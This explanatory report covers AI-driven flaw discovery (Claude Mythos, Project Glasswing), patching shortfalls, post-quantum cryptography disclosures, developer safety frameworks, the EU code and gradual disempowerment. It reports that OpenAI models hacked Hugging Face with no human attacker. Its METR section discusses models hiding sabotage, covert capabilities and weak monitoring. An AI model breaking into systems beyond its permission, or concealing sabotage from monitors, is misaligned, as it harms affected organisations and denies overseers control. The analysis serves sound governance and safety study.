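### What Mythos could do and who had it first

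In April, Anthropic (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It was a general-purpose model, not trained specially for security work. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. The 11 partners named at the launch included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. By May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said then that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

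Anthropic's update includes some evidence about Mythos Preview from outside the company. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

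The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders need to judge this. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) provides limited evidence against him. Pancake maintains radare2, a free program for analysing other software, and had already fixed everything an OpenAI security programme found in it. Anthropic's scanner then produced 372 more reports, and pancake tested them without finding a false alarm. This evidence comes from one project, and the comparison was not controlled because the two companies' scanning tools differed as well as their models.

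There is less doubt that the total number of known flaws rose. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. More entries can mean safer software, because defenders now know about each flaw, but they also mean more work for whoever installs the patches.

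### How many flaws were fixed

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Much of the internet depends on such projects, and volunteers maintain many of them. Outsiders can closely follow only the results of these scans, because large companies often fix their own products without publishing what they found.

The May figures below come from Anthropic's update. The November figures come from its public dashboard, as reported by Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*.

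| Open-source projects | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Share of those that were real | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws patched | 75 | 629 |

After the first row, the May column covers only flaws rated serious, so the two columns are not directly comparable. But the share patched was similar in both, at 14% and 12%.

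VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen traced the difference between 217 and 629 to how the two sides count. The 217 are flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include patches that maintainers published without answering the report. The higher figure is the better measure of safety, since a patch protects users even if the maintainer never replied. VulnCheck also sells data on vulnerabilities, which gives it a reason to be severe. More than 60% of the ledger's entries had appeared since early September, so many maintainers had had little time to respond.

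Still, both counts support the main finding that AI made flaws much easier to find and that people could not keep up with checking and repairing them. In *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic identified its own shortage of human reviewers as the bottleneck. The service it launched in October lets projects ask for free scans, and many now choose to receive reports that nobody has checked.

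This moves the work to the maintainers. Pancake's 372 reports arrived in one email. They were for a hobby project with a single maintainer, and the project's rules call for fixing any known flaw within 24 hours. Mozilla had more than 100 developers work on its 271 for about two months.

The quality of the reports also varies. According to Cornelißen, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings and found only one minor flaw. VulnCheck reports that curl rejected 19 of the 34 later findings it published as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Volunteers have to read every report if they cannot trust Claude's severity ratings, and in an analysis cited by Cornelißen, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as serious while the maintainers rated only 51.3% as serious.

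Companies repairing their own code move much faster because they have paid staff and need nobody else's permission to change it. Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model, and Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

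A capability evaluation would have counted the flaws that Mythos found. To estimate how much protection early access gave, an assessor also needed to know how many people were available to fix those flaws, and accounting for this lowers the estimate. A published patch also does not protect users until they install it, and Anthropic's dashboard does not track installation.

### Wider access and the attacks that followed

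In June, Western intelligence agencies warned that organisations had months, not years, to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning in August. Their open letter, described in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), singled out hospitals and water treatment plants. Unlike the agencies, several signatories sell both AI models and security products.

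Five days later, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities first. OpenAI's announcement came about five months after the Mythos announcement. That is close to the short end of the range for open-weight models, but OpenAI can still monitor how people use Astra and withdraw it if necessary.

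There is little public evidence on attacks. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 catalogue entries to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. That is reassuring about those flaws, and roughly what one would expect if defenders had fixed most of them before attackers could exploit them. But the count leaves out flaws that attackers found themselves and never reported, and a criminal with a Mythos-like model would do the most damage with those.

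The best-known incident of the summer came in July, when OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, with no human attacker involved (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner. Toner says her argument covers misuse by people, not a model acting outside its developer's control. In the Hugging Face case there was no buffer, because the models could do harm before the public had access to them.

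### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage a technology gives to attackers or defenders. In software, both sides can use the same model to look for the same flaws, so the balance depends largely on what each side has to do after finding one.

Attackers need only one unpatched flaw. Suppose defenders have patched 95% of the flaws in a program and an attacker's model finds ten of the flaws at random. The chance that at least one of the ten is unpatched is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the defenders patch 99%, which may be tedious, the chance falls to about 10%.

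Defenders have the advantage that one patch can protect every user of a program. They can also search code for flaws before releasing it, when no attacker can see it. Anthropic therefore expects that models like Mythos will eventually make software much safer, and that the danger lies in the period when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. This is plausible for new software from large companies, but less so for a water company whose control system came from a supplier that no longer exists.

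The cyber-risk models from Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, leave out the defenders' response, so they cannot be used to estimate how much it changes the expected harm. One could include it by adding a term for the share of targets still unpatched when attackers arrive. At the patching speeds in the Verizon report, that share would be about 50% after 55 days and 8% after a year. If attackers chose their targets at random, a one-year head start would lead to 84% fewer successful attacks than a 55-day one.

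Attackers, though, look for organisations that have left the flaw open, and 8% of 10,000 organisations is still 800. A gang that can handle only 200 victims a year would find enough of them in either case, so the longer head start might not reduce its attacks at all. AI may also let the gang handle more victims. A model that includes defence would therefore also need a term for how easily attackers find vulnerable organisations, and the estimated reduction in harm could be anywhere from large to almost zero.

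### Weaknesses in encryption

Some flaws are in the mathematics that many programs share, so no single developer can patch them. Encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. If someone finds a shortcut, every device that depends on the problem must switch to a different method. A switch like this has already begun, because a large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind today's most common methods. NIST, the US standards body, has published replacements called post-quantum standards.

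In 2026, AI models began to produce serious research on encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of a standard cipher. Neither attack affected a system in real use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was close to ideal because the world was already choosing new methods and could test them hard before depending on them.

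The events of early December were more serious. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of the country's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In its notice, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA disclosed that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Eight large technology companies backed the advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

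Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They also brought the migration of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

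Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and people whose devices update automatically would get it without doing anything. The NCSC kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, but Whitehouse said such deadlines "aren't optional".

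Society's defences made the news less alarming than the capability alone would suggest, because a replacement for the affected methods existed and much of the traffic had already moved to it. The British confirmation adds some weight to the companies' account, although the agency depends on its American partner for the information. Nobody outside the companies and agencies involved can check the judgement that there is no immediate threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, points out that neither the companies nor the government had disclosed whether the discovery weakens the affected methods or breaks them completely.

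Secrecy also caused confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical weakness in two of the post-quantum standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the NSA's warning to that research, and the British agency and the companies later clarified that the two were unrelated. The mistake was easy to make, and a manager who believed that the new standards were the ones at risk might have put off the change that the NSA was asking for.

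Replacing encryption before attackers can break it is also harder than patching ordinary software in time. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. An organisation that changes its encryption in 2030 protects what it sends from then on, but not copies made in 2026. If a message sent just before the change has to stay secret for ten years, the old encryption has to remain unbroken until 2040.

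The planned dates leave large gaps. If a hostile state reproduced the discovery by December 2027, Anthropic and OpenAI would already have moved. Google, whose target is 2029 according to Otto, would be exposed for at least another year. American federal agencies would be exposed for up to three years, even though an executive order brought their deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. The announcement may have helped such a state a little, since its researchers now know there is something to find. But a warning with no explanation would have persuaded fewer organisations to spend money on new equipment.

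The November research is a reason to prepare to change encryption methods more than once. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run, though it had found no practical way to break them. The NSA advised organisations to list where they use public-key encryption and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. An organisation that has done this can change its methods again if necessary.

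### Objections to early access for defenders

Project Glasswing and the December disclosure both gave selected defenders a head start, but critics have good grounds to ask how much this protects smaller organisations. Small organisations patch late because they have few technical staff and often cannot shut down a machine to update it. Early access for Microsoft helps a dentist whose computer updates itself overnight, but it does little for a hospital with a scanner that its manufacturer no longer supports, unless someone pays to replace the scanner or separate it from the rest of the network. Anthropic has recognised part of the problem and now plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed.

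A patch can also harm those who are slow to install it, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Before AI, working out the flaw from a patch took skill and time, which gave users some protection. Anthropic warned in its May update that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and cost of exploiting a flaw. The traditional safeguard was to delay publishing the details of a flaw until 90 days after telling the developer, or about 45 days after a patch came out.

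That custom is changing. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, from 2027. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the reason is that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. VulnCheck's count offers some support for this, as the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are about to find the flaw anyway, but it puts pressure on developers and doesn't help an organisation that needs two months to install their fixes.

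The remaining complaint is that Anthropic, a private company, chose the first users of Mythos without needing outside approval. They were mostly large American businesses, and two of them, Amazon and Google, are also investors in Anthropic. No hospital or water company was among those named at the launch. The choice can be defended because billions of people use software from these companies, and a repair at Microsoft reaches more of them than a repair at any hospital. But a company that can protect its partners before their competitors can sell that early protection as a commercial advantage.

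These objections support changing how early access works, but none of them shows that Anthropic should have released Mythos to everyone in April. Attackers would then have had the model on the same day as defenders, and the slowest organisations would have been even worse off. To improve early access, a developer could publish its criteria for choosing partners, reserve places for the suppliers of hospitals and utilities, and pay for some of the repairs its discoveries make necessary.

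Governments could also make the choice themselves, but the December disclosure suggests this would bring its own inequalities. The US government heard first and told the British government through classified channels. Governments without such channels had to plan their responses from a public notice that did not name the algorithm.

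## How developers and the EU count society's defences

Anthropic chose who would get Mythos first, and developers generally also decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. They decide this under a frontier safety framework, published rules that link dangerous capabilities in a company's models to the safeguards it must have. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most efforts to manage these risks are still voluntary. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, so a weakness in a company's rules can end up in legislation.

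### Four companies' rules

The table compares four developers. The first two rows are based on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the others on Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 and Meta's of February 2025. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic's is in its ninth version since 2023), so the older two may no longer match current practice.

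| | What triggers action | Do human trials count? | Do outside defences count? | Can a rival's release loosen a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Yes, as optional extra evidence | They affect which risks the company tracks | Yes, under three conditions |
| Anthropic | A model crosses a threshold for known weapons, new weapons, sabotage by the AI itself or automated research | Yes, but none is compulsory | There is no separate step for them | It can help to justify going ahead, with approval from the board and a trust |
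| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level" in areas such as weapons, hacking and manipulation | Yes, but none is compulsory | They can affect the estimated likelihood and consequences of misuse | Some safeguards may depend on other companies adopting similar ones |
| Meta | A model would greatly help with a listed catastrophe, or "uniquely enable" it | Yes, as evidence of uplift | They affect which catastrophes the company lists | Indirectly, because a second model with the same ability no longer enables the attack "uniquely" |

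The thresholds often describe people as well as models. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. But the tests required for every covered model are automated, with cut-off scores set in advance. Laboratory studies with human participants are among the "deep dives", a second group of tests that the company's Safety Advisory Group can request if it wants more evidence.

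The 2025 laboratory trial showed that a model's high scores on written tests do not always mean that novices using it will succeed. Companies still have good reasons to add safeguards without waiting for a trial. The 2025 trial took eight weeks, and developers now release models faster than anyone could repeat it. OpenAI also treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find ways to get more out of the model. So although a trial that found a lot of uplift would be a strong reason to add a safeguard, one that finds none is a weak reason to remove it.

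### "Net new" and "irremediable" harm

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". A danger is severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No test of a model can show whether a danger meets the last two criteria, so they require a judgement about society.

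A harm is net new if the same kind of attacker could not already cause it with existing tools, at the same scale and for the same cost. The framework gives 2021 as an example of a baseline year. Phishing is an old crime, so it would not qualify by itself. It might qualify if a model let one amateur empty the accounts of a million people, because in 2021 that would have taken a large and skilled gang.

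A harm is instantaneous or irremediable if people feel it immediately, or if it becomes inevitable because nobody can feasibly put it right. A harm that people feel immediately qualifies even if they could repair it later. Suppose an AI-designed disease spread slowly through the world's wheat. If farmers had no resistant varieties, famine might be unavoidable and the danger would qualify. If seed banks held enough resistant seed for everyone to replant, it might not, even though the model would be equally capable.

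This is a sensible way to concentrate on the worst dangers, but a feasible remedy may not be ready yet. For example, a government might be able to build a seed bank within five years but have no seeds stored now. An assessor who counted that seed bank as a defence would remove a danger from the list before anybody was protected.

Both criteria are still in the published framework. In August, OpenAI (2026) promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It used the existing version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's newer practices as still in progress. OpenAI does not appear to have published new criteria since.

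The criteria can exclude risks that a developer once tested for, such as persuasion. OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion when the company dropped the category in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions at a "systemic or societal level". It said it would keep studying persuasion and investigating influence operations outside the framework.

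The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets all the criteria. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denies that this "gets OpenAI off the hook". The framework's first version included a Critical level of persuasion, and he thinks no society could cope with an AI that reached it.

The evidence from elections supports OpenAI's view that persuasion by today's models is not a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic, but it is a poor reason to stop testing models for persuasion before release. The tests cost little compared with a laboratory trial, and the journalists and election officials expected to provide the societal solution would benefit from knowing how persuasive the next model will be.

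### Marginal risk and its six steps

"Net new" is a strict version of marginal risk, which counts only the danger that an AI system adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a paper about models that anyone can download, sets out a six-step method for assessing marginal risk. A bank could apply the method to fraud that uses cloned voices.

1. **Identify the threat.** A fraudster copies a grandchild's voice and phones a pensioner to ask for money.
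2. **Establish the existing risk.** The bank finds out how much its customers already lose to callers who pretend to be relatives.
3. **Examine existing defences.** It checks how often its staff or a delay on large transfers stop the payment.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** It compares losses from cloned voices with losses from ordinary impersonators.
5. **Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Families might agree on a password, for example.
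6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Many victims never learn whether the voice was artificial.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse, on subjects ranging from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found that most had left some out. They concluded that existing work was insufficient to establish how much risk open models added, though this did not show that the models were harmless.

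An assessment of marginal risk can find that a model adds considerable risk or little. In their examples, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added considerable risk in fake intimate images but little in the automatic discovery of software flaws. Newer models have made the judgement about software flaws out of date, so an assessment of marginal risk needs to state when it was made.

The idea soon influenced policy. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used marginal risk to assess open models, and advised the government to monitor them instead of restricting them immediately. AI companies have also adopted the term but changed the comparison. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. The bank in the example compares cloned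 voices with ordinary fraud and checks its own defences, whereas a company using Anthropic's definition compares its model with a rival's and can do so without considering the bank's defences.

### How small additions accumulate

Comparing each release only with the models already available lets harm build up from one release to the next. Suppose fraud costs a country $100 million a year before AI, and a regulator allows any model that adds no more than 10% to the losses at the time of its release. If several companies release models in turn, each adding exactly 10%, the regulator allows every model and annual losses keep rising.

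| Release | Losses before it | Added by the new model | Losses after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 million | $10 million | $110 million |
| Fifth | $146 million | $15 million | $161 million |
| Tenth | $236 million | $24 million | $259 million |

Losses have more than doubled even though every company has obeyed the rule. If banks and police had cut losses by 10% after each release, the total would have ended at about $90 million, so the ratchet does the most damage where defences don't improve. AI would still have added to the country's losses, since the same defences would have reduced them to about $35 million without AI.

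A baseline with a fixed date prevents this. If the regulator refused any model that raised losses more than 50% above their level before AI, it would stop the fifth release. Some companies use fixed baselines in their thresholds. OpenAI's High level for biology compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But a baseline becomes harder to measure as it ages. Search engines now give AI-written answers, so a researcher would struggle to find volunteers who work as people did in 2021.

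Both companies also have rules about rivals that partly undo this protection. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must publicly admit the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition prevents two companies with the same rule from repeatedly weakening their safeguards to undercut each other, because each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the other. It gives little protection when a rival has no safeguards, since almost any safeguard would meet it. Protection then depends mostly on the first condition, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

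There is a real argument for such rules when anyone can download a dangerous model, because a second company that withholds a similar one prevents little harm and loses customers who would have been safer with its product. The argument is weaker when the first model is available only through a company's own service. Suppose a criminal has a 10% chance of getting round the safeguards on each of two such models. If the two chances are independent, releasing the second model raises the criminal's chance of getting past at least one from 10% to 19%, even though the second model can do nothing that the first could not.

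Anthropic's rules changed more. According to GovAI, the company originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

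Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make its own contribution look small, a situation Mowshowitz summarises in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as "you should see the other guy". If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board. This requirement is useful because it makes it harder for Anthropic to justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals, but it does not limit total risk or give any outsider a vote.

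Companies can also be more cautious than their rules require. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. In August OpenAI described a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Some work on Astra continued under the company's strictest security, so whether OpenAI kept to the rule depends on whether that security was adequate, which OpenAI again judges for itself.

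### What the EU's code asks for

The EU has turned part of this practice into law. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta declined, though the Act still applies to its models.

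The Act uses "systemic risk" for risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models and could affect the EU market on a large scale, for example by endangering public health or security. The term is easily confused with harm at the societal level. The code requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. A developer could investigate the first largely by asking a model questions about virology, which is a capability evaluation. A study of how chatbots affect local newspapers would be a systemic impact evaluation, but harm to newspapers is not one of the four risks.

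The code does require developers to consider more than test scores. Its provisions on context fall into three areas.

Developers have to consider how people will foreseeably use the model, what tools and software will be connected to it, and how many users it will have. A model that can only answer questions may pose less risk than the same model with access to a company's computers.

The code lists the offence-defence balance as a possible source of risk, along with the number, ability and motivation of people who might misuse the model. Developers must also gather information from sources other than the model, such as past incidents or interviews with experts. The code requires them to consider these matters, but not to measure how quickly hospitals install patches.

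**Similar models.** A developer can do less testing if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The developer must know enough about the reference model to compare the two, and must have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A rival's model doesn't qualify just because it has been released. The code tolerates negligible differences in safety, so regulators would still need to watch for a long series of them adding up.

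The law has already widened the range of harms OpenAI covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with European and Californian rules, while calling the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its own approach. Under the new document, a severe harm can be a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths in the company's own definition. The document also restores harmful manipulation, including interference in elections, to the risks OpenAI covers.

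The company has added manipulation to the risks it covers, but so far it has not added much of a test for it. It has set three capability levels for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach exploratory. It prefers to monitor use after release. This has some merit, because real influence campaigns are better evidence of harm than a paid experiment. But monitoring cannot delay a release, and a company may not see what happens to a message after a user copies it to another platform.

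OpenAI also says it records the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. This could be the most useful step in the procedure for considering society's defences. For example, a company that released a cyber model because most utilities were patching quickly could record the patching rate it had assumed and reconsider the release if the rate fell. OpenAI's public document gives no example of such a condition.

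### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some dangers, such as misalignment, depend much less on society's defences. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and a developer needs to know about this before trusting the model with important work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low. The first of its eight main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would let them do harm unnoticed. Others concerned how likely hidden misalignment was and whether safeguards would limit the damage.

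In October, the evaluation organisation METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

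It can be reasonable to accept a conclusion while distrusting most of the reasons for it. Suppose a catastrophe requires that the model can hide sabotage, that it is inclined to attempt it, and that monitoring fails to catch it. An optimist puts the probability of the second condition at 10% and the third at 20%. A pessimist puts them at 30% and 50%. If the three conditions are independent, these invented figures give the following chances of catastrophe.

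| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance that the model can hide sabotage | 0.1% | 0.75% |
| 80% chance that it can | 1.6% | 12% |

Both people can call the risk low while the model is probably incapable. Once it is probably capable, they disagree about something that could decide whether the company should continue. METR's verdict is therefore reassuring about last July's models but gives little reassurance about later ones.

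Showing that a model cannot yet do something is often easier than showing that it never would, and here a narrow technical assessment of capability was enough for a tentative verdict. Anthropic listed ways this reasoning might fail, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, or might gain them suddenly. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment in another section of the document. Such a review may catch errors, but it is weak evidence of alignment, since a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

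Looking further beyond the company would not have fixed the main weakness. A hospital's backup generator might limit the damage from a misaligned AI, but researchers cannot learn from the generator whether the AI is misaligned. For that, they would need better ways to examine the model and to test it without the model recognising the test. The weakness in monitoring, by contrast, partly concerns what people do with an alert and whether they can stop an agent in time, and a hazard analysis of the company could examine both.

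The review also shows the value of giving outside reviewers access to unpublished material. METR became more doubtful about monitoring because of material that was missing from the published version. Anthropic requires a full external review only when a report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated research and important evidence has been redacted from that report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, but readers of a redacted report would benefit from one well before models reach that threshold.

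### Duties for developers and money for defences

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments address both AI developers and the society around them. The first half of its Advanced AI Framework would apply to companies that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report every six months and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 15 days. An independent evaluator would review each company's work. For high-stakes cases, Anthropic suggests that a government agency could assign highly rated evaluators at random, so that companies could not choose lenient ones.

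The second half proposes that governments invest in resilience. Besides the biological defences, it covers cybersecurity. Governments would pay for engineers to work at water companies, school districts and rural electricity suppliers that cannot afford their own. They would keep a reserve of the specialised equipment that power grids need, because replacements can take a long time to arrive. They would also fund national agencies to handle 10 to 100 times today's volume of reported software flaws and respond in under seven days, which would address the bottleneck that Anthropic's own scanning made worse.

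One can object that this shifts responsibility, because Anthropic builds the models that make the new defences urgent and then asks taxpayers to pay for those defences. The resilience half of the proposal has no levy on developers. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about OpenAI's decision on persuasion, and the complaint is stronger against a company that wants public money spent.

Anthropic opposes any rule that would let a company escape liability simply by complying with federal requirements, so victims could still sue under state law. It also discusses ways for a government agency to fine a developer or block further releases. These positions partly answer the objection that Anthropic is handing its responsibilities to society, since a company trying to do that would be unlikely to ask for either. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), went further in his November essay, *We Must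 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His five principles for legislation all concern what developers do, and they include embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly asks governments to set safety requirements for developers and to invest in cyber defence. It calls the present a "defender's window", in which defenders may have a temporary advantage. The complaint about responsibility is easier to understand here, because OpenAI cites its own models' break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that the industry needs stronger standards.

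The two halves of Anthropic's proposal are also only loosely connected. An independent evaluator could consider water companies' unpatched systems when judging the risk of a new model, but the proposal does not require it. One advantage is that a developer cannot win permission for a release merely because a government has promised to improve its defences, but an agency might approve a model because of the developer's safeguards while the engineers meant to help the water companies are still waiting for funding.

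## When AI weakens the institutions that must adapt

Anthropic's proposal relies on governments to pay engineers, stock spare equipment and supervise developers. Governments do these things partly because they need their citizens to work, pay taxes and obey the law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove that need. Governments, markets and cultures would then have less reason to serve people, and the adaptation cycle would break down because the people harmed could no longer make anyone respond.

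### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how far an institution or AI system gives people what they want. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
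3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others.
6. If all of them drift in the same direction, people may permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might not survive.

In the economy, companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers have received around 60% of American GDP for over a century. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year and workers receive $60 billion of it. AI then raises output to $300 billion and total pay to $90 billion. Workers are 50% better off, but their share has halved to 30%, and companies have more reason to cater to whoever receives the rest. Kulveit and colleagues call this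 relative disempowerment, and it could look like a boom. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

States depend on people for taxes, officials and soldiers. If workers' taxes supply 70% of a government's revenue, a general strike soon empties the treasury, but the government can wait much longer if that 70% comes from taxes on AI companies. Some oil-rich states already have another source of income and can be less responsive to their citizens as a result. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, a risk that a government with automated forces might not face.

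The argument about culture is more speculative. A belief that badly damaged the people who held it used to have limited reach, because it needed living followers to pass it on. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief whatever happened to its followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not be able to rescue a failing one. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, for example, citizens would come to depend on the state just when it stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their AI profits to lobby against the tax.

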